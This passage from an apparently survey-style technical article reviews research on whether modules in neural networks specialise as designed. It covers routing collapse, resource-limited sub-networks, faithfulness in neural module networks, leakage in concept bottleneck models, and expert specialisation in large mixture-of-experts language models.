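A module that has learned less than the others therefore keeps its examples long enough to learn from them. The method needs no load balancing. Kirsch and colleagues also found that collapsed networks fit the data worse than the others, so collapse in their experiments was a failure to find the best solution, not an efficient use of fewer modules.

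They tested the method on a task with two clusters of inputs, where the correct output was the input rotated for one cluster and rescaled for the other. Two modules solved it perfectly, each learning one transformation. Mittal and colleagues seldom saw this result in their systems, but they found that the difficulty grows with the number of rules, and this task has only two.

On a small collection of English text, a network that chose one of 15 modules for each word reached a perplexity of 229.7, against 241.3 for a network that always ran the same three modules. Some modules handled recognisable contexts, such as numerals or the beginnings of sentences. Choosing three of the 15 was harder to learn and gave a perplexity of 246.5. On the image collection CIFAR10, modules improved accuracy on the training images but not on new ones, because the router had learned peculiarities of the training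 set.

Fixing collapse doesn't guarantee specialisation either. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a change to the router spread the work over more experts, but accuracy rose only from 66.5 to 67.8 per cent, well within the variation between runs. Six runs were enough to rule out a gain of more than about seven points, but not a gain of a few points. Among three runs of the original model, the most accurate was also the most collapsed, using the equivalent of about one and a half experts. If the experts had learned complementary skills, using more of them should have helped.

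### When separate wiring produces separate functions

Two modules can also divide the work without a router if there are few enough connections between them. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) returned to their earlier experiment, in which two linked sub-networks each see a handwritten digit. This time they used 25 neurons on each side and varied the neurons, links, inputs and timing.

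They again used three measures. The first is how accurately a probe can read each digit from one sub-network. The second, an ablation, is how much worse a shared readout becomes at identifying each digit when one sub-network is masked. The third is how similar a sub-network's internal states remain when one digit is held fixed and the other varies. They rescaled each result so that 0 means no link between a sub-network and a digit and 1 means a perfect link. A sub-network's specialisation is its score for one digit minus its score for the other. For example, a probe might read a sub-network's own digit with 95 per cent accuracy and the other digit with 55 per cent, where guessing gives 10 per cent. The rescaled scores are then 0.94 and 0.50, so the specialisation is 0.44. If the other sub-network has the same scores with the digits swapped, the whole network also scores 0.44.

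Structural separation has its own measure, $Q$. If a fraction $p$ of the possible links between the two sides exists, then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1 - p}{1 + p}$$

which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. A $Q$ of 0.4 corresponds to about 11 per cent of the links, or some 70 of the possible 625 in each direction. Béna and Goodman call networks above this level very modular, but specialisation was still weak on all three measures, and it rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. Extra links also made the networks more accurate, so the most specialised ones were not the best at the task.

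How limited resources must be for sub-networks to specialise depends on the inputs they receive. When each sub-network received only its own digit, the number of links mattered most. When both received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and specialisation was weaker overall. Specialisation appeared in that case when a sub-network became too small to recognise both digits alone. This threshold depends on how hard the task is, so it can't be given as a fixed number of neurons.

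Specialisation also depended strongly on the data. The more often the two digits were equal, the less the sub-networks specialised, because each digit then carried information about the other. Letters drawn from two different sets produced stronger specialisation than digits drawn from a single set.

When each sub-network had its own output and the answer came from the more confident one, specialisation fell. Often one sub-network learned both digits and determined the answer, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably also a division of labour, though their measures don't detect it.

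The degree of specialisation also changed while the network processed a single pair of digits. In densely linked networks, it dropped as soon as the two sides communicated. With noisy images it kept falling, because each new view gave them more to exchange. A test at only the last step would have missed the earlier specialisation.

Pressures other than scarce links can also make modules specialize. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained a recurrent network on a memory task with two independent channels. The network's two groups of neurons separated only when the training loss penalized the information they shared. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made groups of neurons compete for inputs, which tied the groups' activity to image classes with almost no loss of accuracy. Forcing the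 connections into clusters reduced accuracy and didn't produce meaningful roles.

### Learning the same function twice

A good division of labour also means reusing a module when the same job comes up again. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for both separation and reuse in networks with no built-in modules. They froze a trained network and then trained a *mask*, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero. They trained the mask to perform well on one sub-task, with a penalty for each weight kept, so the remaining weights are roughly the part of the network that the sub-task needs. Inverting the mask removes that part and leaves the rest.

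The first task was to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, as instructed. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle, so the networks separated them to some extent. A feed-forward network reduced to its addition weights tended to add even when instructed to multiply.

The second task was to add two pairs of numbers, $a + b$ and $c + d$, where each pair had its own input and output units. The ideal solution is one adder used twice, but the networks learned two separate adders. In a recurrent network, removing the weights needed for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100 to 2 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 100. In a feed-forward network, accuracy fell to 20 per cent on the first sum and 94 per cent on the second. Presenting the pairs one at a time, so that a single adder could have served both, made no difference.

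Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where inputs enter and outputs leave than on whether the computation is the same. They tentatively suggest that reuse requires a network to bring data from different places to one module in a common format, which is hard for ordinary networks to learn because the same weights must both move the data and transform it.

A similar pattern appeared in SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Networks trained on the full range of commands still had weights specific to particular combinations. A mask fitted to examples in which "jump" never appeared with other words removed nearly half the output weights for the jump move, and the network then did poorly on combinations that included jumping. A network that applied one general rule for "twice" to every action would have kept the weights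 it needed for those combinations.

Training a mask, like training a probe, can create an ability instead of finding one the network already had. Béna and Goodman point out that a mask can pick out a sub-network that performs well even from random weights. In their 2021 experiments, masks worked substantially better on trained networks, which suggests that the masks found something training had put there.

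### Conditions for finding the right division

Theory gives some idea of when modules can find the intended division. In the linear setting of *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026), a single model that can't tell its tasks apart converges to the weighted average of the ideal models for the separate tasks. If half the data follow $y = 2x$ and half follow $y = 4x$, it learns $y = 3x$, which is wrong for both.

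Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, study a harder case. Each input belongs to a hidden cluster with its own target function. A further function is common to the clusters, but its contributions have opposite signs and cancel over the data as a whole. They prove that there are tasks of this kind on which a single network never picks up the common function. A mixture of experts does learn it, with probability of at least 0.99, if training goes through these stages:

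1. The experts train while the router stays fixed. Small random differences between them grow until each has partly learned one cluster's function.
2. The router trains, and uses those differences to match clusters to experts.
3. The experts start again from random weights and learn from the inputs that the router now sends them.
4. A final stage fits the experts' output weights.

The proof also requires clusters that the router can distinguish using the input, nearly unrelated functions, and somewhat more experts than clusters. The first stage has to be long because the router can't learn where to send inputs until the experts differ. In a demonstration with two clusters and eight experts, this stage took 3.5 million steps, and the router then needed only 300. Ordinary end-to-end training lacks both these stages and the guarantee.

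Even a perfect fit to the available data may leave the individual experts uncertain. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, assume that the data really come from $k$ experts, that $k$ is known, and that the fitting procedure finds the best solution. With $n$ examples, the error of the overall prediction shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, however similar the experts are. When all the experts run on every input, the bound on the error of each one is instead proportional to

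$$\Delta^{-(2k-2)} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two most similar experts. With four experts, halving $\Delta$ multiplies this bound by 64. The reason is that similar experts can make errors that cancel in the sum, so the combined output is right although its parts are wrong.

Running fewer experts at a time reduces the problem. With two active experts, halving $\Delta$ multiplies the corresponding factor by 4, although the bound then covers only the inputs on which an expert is active and also includes other constants. With one active expert, the dependence on $\Delta$ disappears because no other expert can offset its errors. These are upper bounds on the error, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the true errors grow as fast.

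A designer who already knows the right division can also build it into the connections. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) analyse linear networks whose inputs describe each object by general features, such as size, shape and colour, and by a marker unique to that object. With three two-valued features there are eight objects, and four random examples are enough to learn the feature rules with 91 per cent probability, but the markers have to be learned one object at a time. Jarvis and colleagues prove that a fully connected network always mixes the two kinds of information, and so generalises less well to new objects. Separating only the outputs is not enough, because the module for features specialises fully only if it has no connection to the markers on either the input or the output side.

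One example is a module meant to recognise red. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, it may learn to detect the logo or typical features of cars, and then do badly at finding a red ball.

When the connections match the task, modules can learn their intended functions very well. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), two modules each received one number, and the target was a function of the sum of two terms, one computed from each number. For a bell-shaped target, each term should be a quadratic. The modules learned quadratics that were correct up to a constant factor and an added constant, and the network generalised far beyond its training range. These differences in scale and offset are harmless, like a change of units. But the designers had to know in advance that the task split into two terms and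 which input each term used.

### From small tasks to large models

The failures in these experiments carry over to large models better than the successes do. One clear counterexample, such as Béna and Goodman's, refutes the claim that separate modules guarantee separate functions. A success on two rules, or with connections that match a known structure, is much weaker evidence about a model trained on text from across the internet, where nobody knows the rules or how many there are.

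The amount of collapse in small networks is also a poor guide to the amount in large ones. Mittal and colleagues blended all the modules' outputs, used simple deterministic rules and unlimited data, gave every system as many modules as rules, and did not tune the training settings. Large mixture-of-experts models run only a few experts per token and usually balance the load. Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as a possible remedy, and leave open whether running only some modules would improve specialisation or make collapse worse.

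Tests of the designer's modules can also miss a division of labour that cuts across those modules. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that a function can occupy its own set of directions in a network's internal state even when every neuron responds to several tasks. Béna and Goodman acknowledge a similar limit in their work, since they measured only the two sub-networks they had built.

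Outside artificial tasks, the researcher's idea of the right division of labour may itself be doubtful. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained experts to reconstruct simple drawings without class labels. Some drawings of cats that looked like faces went to the expert for faces, and with 23 experts, pencils went to different experts depending on their orientation. These are mistakes if judged by the labels "cat" and "pencil", but a drawing's shape may well be more useful than its label for reconstructing it.

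## Do modules named for a reasoning step or a concept do what the name says?

Neural module networks have modules named for reasoning steps, such as finding or counting. Concept bottleneck models have a unit for each item on a list of human concepts, such as "has black wings". In both, designers define each role precisely enough that people can write down the correct output for a given input. Researchers have tested both on real photographs, which aren't generated from rules that someone wrote.

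### A sentence turned into a program

A neural module network works in two stages. A parser turns a sentence into a small program, and the network then runs the program on an image or a passage of text, using one module for each type of step. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

Suppose the picture shows two dogs, and only one is black. If every module does its job, the steps come out as follows.

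| Step | Correct output |
|---|---|
| find[dogs] | both dogs |
| filter[black] | the black dog |
| count, applied to each | 2 and 1 |
| equal | false |

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that correctly answered "false" although its find module missed one of the dogs. The paper explains that find had learned to perform filter's function too, so it selected only black dogs instead of all dogs. If the later modules had worked as named, they would have counted one dog and one black dog and returned "true". At least one of them must also have failed to perform its named function, and the errors cancelled out, so the program did not accurately describe the network's reasoning.

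### Scoring each step

Subramanian and colleagues tested image networks on NLVR2, where a network must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per image, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. A selected box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with a hand-drawn box. The F1 score combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. The detector sometimes proposes no suitable box, so even perfect modules would score only 0.89. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so parser mistakes can't explain low scores.

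| Network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, a model without such modules | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Small count module | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Small count module, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Small count module, pre-trained find and filter | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Small count module, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

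The network with the flexible count module was almost as accurate as LXMERT, the model it was based on, but its modules' outputs rarely matched their roles. The best combination of changes raised the score for this match (faithfulness) to 0.47, about half of what was attainable, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

The scores depend on how one averages them. The table averages over examples. Counting each use of a module separately raised the worst network's score from 0.11 to 0.39 and the best network's from 0.47 to 0.55. The difference between them was then less than half as large, but still statistically significant. Scores also varied with the object. In one network, the find module scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins.

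The text networks answered questions from DROP, a reading test that often requires comparing or adding numbers in a passage. Here a module spreads its probability over the words of the passage, and for 215 questions people marked the spans $s_1, \dots, s_N$ that each module should select. The score is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$. Lower is better. With one correct span, a module that puts 0.9 of its probability there scores 0.11, and one that puts 0.01 there scores 4.6. If there are two spans, even a perfect module can do no better than 1.39, because it has to divide its probability between them. The score is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for judging one by itself. A network trained only on answers and some correct programs scored 11.2.

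### How a step moves into another module

One cause of low faithfulness was the flexible version of the count module, which received the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities from the previous step and processed them with its own layers. It could therefore find and filter objects itself, so improving the earlier modules would have done little to raise accuracy. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though the probabilities from the find module were meaningless for most boxes.

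The opposite extreme is a count module that adds up the probabilities and has nothing to learn, so only better probabilities can correct a wrong count. But it counts a dog twice if two boxes cover the same dog, and it counts one object if 20 boxes each have a probability of 5 per cent. The small count module, a compromise, has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to visual features, but it can learn to discount overlapping and improbable boxes. It was as faithful as plain addition and slightly more accurate.

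A second cause was that modern language models represent a word differently depending on its context, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may already encode that the car is red. A find module that receives only this vector can learn to pick out red cars, which makes filter redundant. One network selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and find was selecting for llamas that were eating. Subramanian and colleagues fixed this example by blanking out the other words before computing the representation. Across the test examples, this raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

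A module may also learn to do an extra step when the designer leaves out the module for that step. The program for finding the longest touchdown in a report of a football game is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`. Without the outer module, `find[touchdown]` has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself to get the answer right. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened the faithfulness score on text from 6.5 to 8.4. Adding a module can also reduce faithfulness if it lets the network bypass the others. One version of the network could use a module called extract-answer, which takes the answer straight from the passage. Removing it improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9, but the F1 score for the final answers fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

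The remaining change gave some modules their own training signal. For images, the researchers first trained find and filter on another collection of images with labelled objects. For text, they used simple rules to guess the correct outputs of the modules that find numbers and dates. The text score improved from 11.2 to 6.5 without making the answers worse. The find and filter modules for text also improved without such a signal, probably because the modules that look for numbers and dates depend on their output.

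### Do faithful modules cope better with new questions?

Subramanian and colleagues tested on images whether networks handle new combinations of jobs better when their modules do their intended jobs more faithfully. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. One test used longer programs than those in training, another used programs with at least two filter steps after training on programs with at most one, and a third used a pairing of modules that never occurred in training.

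A test on text gave the opposite result. The networks were trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Giving modules their own training signal raised the F1 score for the answers from 32.3 to 78.3. That signal also gave the network extra information about numbers and dates, so greater faithfulness may not be the only reason for the gain. The image result is also inconclusive, because even the most faithful image network reached only about half the attainable score. The tests therefore can't show how well a network of truly faithful modules would generalise.

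### Concepts as a bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, assigns each concept to a single unit. One network, $g$, maps an input to a list of concept values, and a second network, $f$, predicts the label from those values alone, so the output is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and the label is the severity of arthritis. A doctor can read the concept values and correct a wrong one, which may change the predicted label.

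End-to-end training on the label alone would not tie a unit to its concept, so each concept value also has its own training signal. There are three ways to combine the two kinds of training:

- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts, and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the values that $g$ produces.
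- In joint training, both learn together from the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts.

The concept values are usually soft, meaning they can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The training objective rewards a value for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective.

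Information in a concept value beyond the concept itself is called *leakage*. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define the part that concerns the label as a conditional mutual information,

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

where $c$ stands for the true concepts and $\hat{c}$ for the predicted values. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows the true concepts. The second is what remains once one also knows the predicted values. If the values add nothing, the two terms are equal and the leakage is zero.

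### One concept that does the work of ten

Joint training encourages leakage, because any extra information about the label reduces the total error. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) jointly trained models on knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time, and compared each with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. For the tenth concept, the predictor had a typical error of 0.80 severity grades. The jointly trained model had an error of only 0.44, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. Its single concept unit must have carried much more information than the concept itself.

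Independently trained models did about as well as the true concepts, with an error of 0.79 for the tenth. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only method that meets the original aims. However, independent and sequential training produce the same $g$, so any extra information in the concept values is present in both. Under independent training, $f$ isn't trained on those values, so it can't learn to use the leaked information.

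They also mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept value. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg, even with independent training. This is weaker evidence, since they suspect that such maps may be ill suited to concept models. But the training data could plausibly explain the result. All training pictures of a species have the same concept labels, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts its wing pattern.

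### How two digits help to classify the others

Leakage can also occur when training does not reward it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the task of telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. They chose two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct label for both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, so the labels gave no information about the task, and accuracy should have been 50 per cent. They first trained the concept network without showing it which digits were odd or even. A second network, trained to do the task from the first network's two outputs, reached 69 per cent accuracy.

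That accuracy gives a minimum for the leakage. The true concepts leave the full uncertainty of an even two-way choice, so $H(y \mid c)$ is 1 bit. By a standard result called Fano's inequality, a guess between two options with error rate $e$ implies a remaining uncertainty of at most

$$-e \log_2 e - (1 - e) \log_2 (1 - e)$$

which is 0.89 bits for $e = 0.31$. The two concept values therefore leaked at least 0.11 bits about whether the digit was odd or even.

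The reason is that a soft value depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with four clusters of points in a plane, where the concept is whether a point lies above the horizontal axis. If the concept unit applies the usual S-shaped function, $1/(1 + e^{-h})$, to a point's height $h$, it gives these values at the cluster centres.

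| Height | True concept | Label | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | 0 | 0.12 |
| −1 | no | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0.88 |

For each value of the concept, half the clusters have label 0 and half have label 1, so the true concept is useless for predicting the label. But the soft value identifies the cluster, and therefore the label. In the experiment, where points were scattered around the cluster centres, soft values gave an accuracy of 86 per cent, and rounding them to 0 or 1 reduced it to 50 per cent. In a version of the digit experiment, rounding reduced accuracy from 67 to 51 per cent.

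Rounding removes this leakage but also any measure of the concept network's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues instead ran the concept network many times with random units switched off, rounded each result and averaged the rounded values. On the digits, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent. On a dataset built so that points with an ambiguous concept all had the same label, accuracy rose from 52 to 95 per cent. They count that gain as legitimate use of uncertainty. By the formula above it is leakage too, because the values carry information about the label that the true concepts do not.

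Even yes-or-no concepts can describe an input in ways that nobody intended. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless concepts by randomly cutting the space of digit images and recording which side of each cut an image fell on. With 100 such concepts, the true yes-or-no values alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78 per cent accuracy, and soft values gave 92 per cent. The second network received only the true concepts in the 78 per cent case, so that result isn't leakage under the mutual-information definition. Still, good predictions from a long list of concepts don't prove that the concepts are meaningful for the task.

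### A spare unit and uncorrelated concepts

Another possible remedy is to add a unit for information that the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of them are. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be certain of the label when they agree but has to guess when they differ, so the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent. A jointly trained model with units for just two concepts still exceeded 90 per cent, because both units also carried information about the third. The researchers then added a spare unit with no assigned concept, but it did not reliably learn the third concept, and the two named units still carried information about it.

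They also tested concept whitening, a method that makes the units' outputs uncorrelated, and could still predict each concept from the units meant for the others. Uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. A number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, for example, is uncorrelated with its square but completely determines it. The method also checks purity on a single summary value per concept, while the final classifier receives a more detailed representation that can hold much more information.

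### Measuring leakage in trained models

Accuracy can't reveal leakage, even when measured on both the concepts and the label. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional scenes, giving the concept error a different weight in each. Both models had 100 per cent accuracy on the concepts and the labels. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept values, which could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with the true values of 0 or 1. One model kept its label accuracy, but the other's fell by 67 percentage points because its final network had come to depend on fine differences between the predicted values.

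Parisini and colleagues score the leakage in each concept value by comparing what it reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

A companion score measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about one another than the true concepts do. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the label score and the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced the predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The label score can miss some leakage when a unit has learned its concept badly, because the information about the label that the unit loses can offset the information that has leaked in. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues avoids this problem but is hard to estimate. In their tests on artificial data, it followed the true trend, but some estimates were negative, which a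 true amount of information cannot be.

Parisini and colleagues used these scores to look for the causes of leakage. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts that the task needs. It also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the final network was too simple for the task, because training then moved the missing computation into the concept values. The count module had the opposite problem, since it was so powerful that it took over the work of the modules before it. Putting more weight on the concept error reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and too much weight could increase it again.

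Almudévar and colleagues measured more broadly how much the concept values reveal about image features that are not on the list of concepts. They also built a stricter model that gives each unit a fixed target for its concept, such as 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and adds a penalty that grows with the distance from that target. In the example of the four clusters, this would push both "no" clusters towards the same value, so the unit's value would no longer show the label.

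In the table, leakage is the percentage of the uncertainty about an unlisted feature that the units' values remove beyond what the true concepts already remove. All the unlisted features here relate to the label.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, strict model | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, strict model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
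| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the three collections of natural photographs, the ordinary concept bottleneck leaked about as much as a network without concepts. On Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts for its size and colour, which reveal little about shape. The ordinary bottleneck was right every time, while the strict model did little better than guessing among four shapes, so nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy must have come from leaked information. Its concept values also revealed the angle of view, which was irrelevant to the task.

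The strict model predicted the concepts almost as well as the ordinary one, scoring at most half a point lower on the photographs. So its units still predicted the concepts they were named for, and they carried less other information. But the penalty barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is difficult when images vary a lot.

### Is leakage always a fault?

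*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a model's concepts do not include scales, it can't reliably recognise reptiles unless that information reaches the final network in some other way. In such cases, the image contains information about the label that the true concepts lack ($I(y; x \mid c) > 0$), and a model that passes on only its concepts can't use it.

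Espinosa Zarlenga proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it. In *benign leakage*, the representation of each concept has one part for the concept, which a user's correction overwrites, and a remainder $R$. The remainders together should supply the information about the label that the concepts lack, so that $I(y; R \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$, and whatever a concept contributes to the label should stay in its own part. To encourage this, training includes an extra label error, calculated with every concept set to its true value, so the final network has to learn to use true concepts and the remainders have to supply what those concepts lack.

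The main test used photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units and the new training term was 73.3 per cent accurate, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model with independent training. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting the first model's concept predictions improved its answers. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's final layer. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two independently trained models with different random starts. Without the new term, the overlap was only 2.0.

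These results suggest that the named units kept their roles, but not that the named concepts explain the answer. Little can be inferred from five large weights about the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The model clearly used information from outside the list, since it did better with several concepts corrected than the independent model did with all of them corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. This confuses explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's answer. A model that passes on only its concepts may often be wrong about the species, but the concept values still fully determine its answer.

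Parisini and colleagues consider a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode clues about spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also overwrites those clues, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

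They also question whether a good response to corrections proves that a model uses its concepts properly. In concept embedding models, each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. If training includes corrections, the network can learn to put more information about the label into whichever vector the correct answer will select. Corrections then help even if the concept itself matters little. Parisini and colleagues found this pattern on two of five datasets. The objection applies less to Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 extra units, because a correction in that model writes a fixed value, which can't carry hidden information.

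Each side concedes a good deal to the other. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections useless, and shows several models in which it does. He also says it is legitimate to worry about shortcuts, which may fail when conditions change, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. His training term does not directly force a concept's information to stay in its own part. He relies instead on training's tendency to favour simple solutions, which he presents as a hypothesis.

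Among the critics, Almudévar and colleagues accept that removing leakage must reduce accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. They suggest a separate unit for the missing information, similar to Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal. Parisini and colleagues concede that leakage is often unavoidable with soft values and may be acceptable in some uses. For high-risk uses, they object that nobody yet has a general method for interpreting separate units, and that a model may still rely on these units so heavily that it bypasses its named concepts.

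## Do the experts in large language models divide the work by subject?

The designers of neural module networks and concept bottleneck models state what each module should output, but most designers of MoE language models do not. Researchers studying the experts have therefore had to propose roles themselves, usually starting with a division by subject, and check them against trained models.

### The plan behind DeepSeekMoE

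In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) came closer than most designers to assigning roles to experts. They saw two obstacles to specialisation. When a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each receives many kinds of token and has to store very different knowledge in the same parameters. Tokens of every kind also need some common knowledge, so several experts learn separate copies of it.

To separate the kinds of knowledge, they cut each expert into smaller ones and ran more of them per token. With 16 experts and two active, the router has 120 combinations to choose from. Splitting each expert into four and running eight of the 64 pieces costs the same and allows about 4.4 billion combinations. To avoid duplicate copies of common knowledge, they added shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of shared experts and $\mathcal{T}$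 is the set that the router picks from the rest, the experts' combined output is

$$y = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} E_j(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

The shared experts were meant to take over the common knowledge and leave the routed ones free to specialise.

To test this, Dai and colleagues used a trained model with two billion parameters, in which each layer had one shared expert and 63 routed ones. They switched off the shared expert and let the router pick one more routed expert instead, which kept the amount of computation the same. The loss on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which is worse than the 2.060 of an ordinary model with a tenth as many parameters. They conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed ones lack.

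The result shows that the model depends on its shared expert, but not what that expert has learned. The shared expert contributes to every token, and the routed experts never trained without it, so removing it would probably do great harm whatever it had learned. A test of its assigned role would have to separate common knowledge from other knowledge, for instance by comparing how much the removal harms performance on everyday words and on technical terms.

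In another test, they blocked the routed experts that the router ranked highest. This hurt DeepSeekMoE more than it hurt a larger conventional model with the same initial loss, which suggests that DeepSeekMoE's routed experts duplicate one another less. That fits the stated aim of "non-overlapping and focused knowledge", but experts can avoid overlap without each having a subject.

### Mixtral and OLMoE give different answers

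In the same month, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, tested whether experts specialize by subject in their model, Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and runs two for each token. They counted how often the router chose each expert on several parts of the Pile dataset, in the first, middle and last layers. To their surprise, the router sent arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers to the experts in very similar proportions. Only a synthetic set of mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution, which they attributed to its artificial and narrow language.

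The patterns they did find concerned the form of the text. Indentation in program code always went to the same experts, and the word "self" in Python often did. Consecutive tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, they had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance.

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active. If tokens were routed at random, each expert would receive 12.5 per cent of the tokens from any source. One expert in the first layer received nearly every token from arXiv, and many others received well above or below 12.5 per cent from particular sources. Tokens from general web text were spread much more evenly. Muennighoff and colleagues also applied the same count to Mixtral and found even proportions, so the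 disagreement comes from the models, not the method.

A high share, like a high lift, does not make an expert a specialist. If arXiv supplies 1 per cent of all tokens and an expert processes 12.5 per cent of them, arXiv makes up only 8 per cent of the expert's tokens even if the expert receives every arXiv token.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts are alike because its developers started from an ordinary trained model, Mistral, instead of from random weights. Experts that start with the same weights may never become very different. The number of experts could also matter. *ReMoE* (2024) describes a small conventional model, also with eight experts, in which most experts received roughly equal shares of six sources. In a version with a different type of router, the shares were clearly uneven. In one middle layer, a single expert received more than half of the tokens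 from arXiv, GitHub and the question site StackExchange, which have formulas and code in common rather than a subject.

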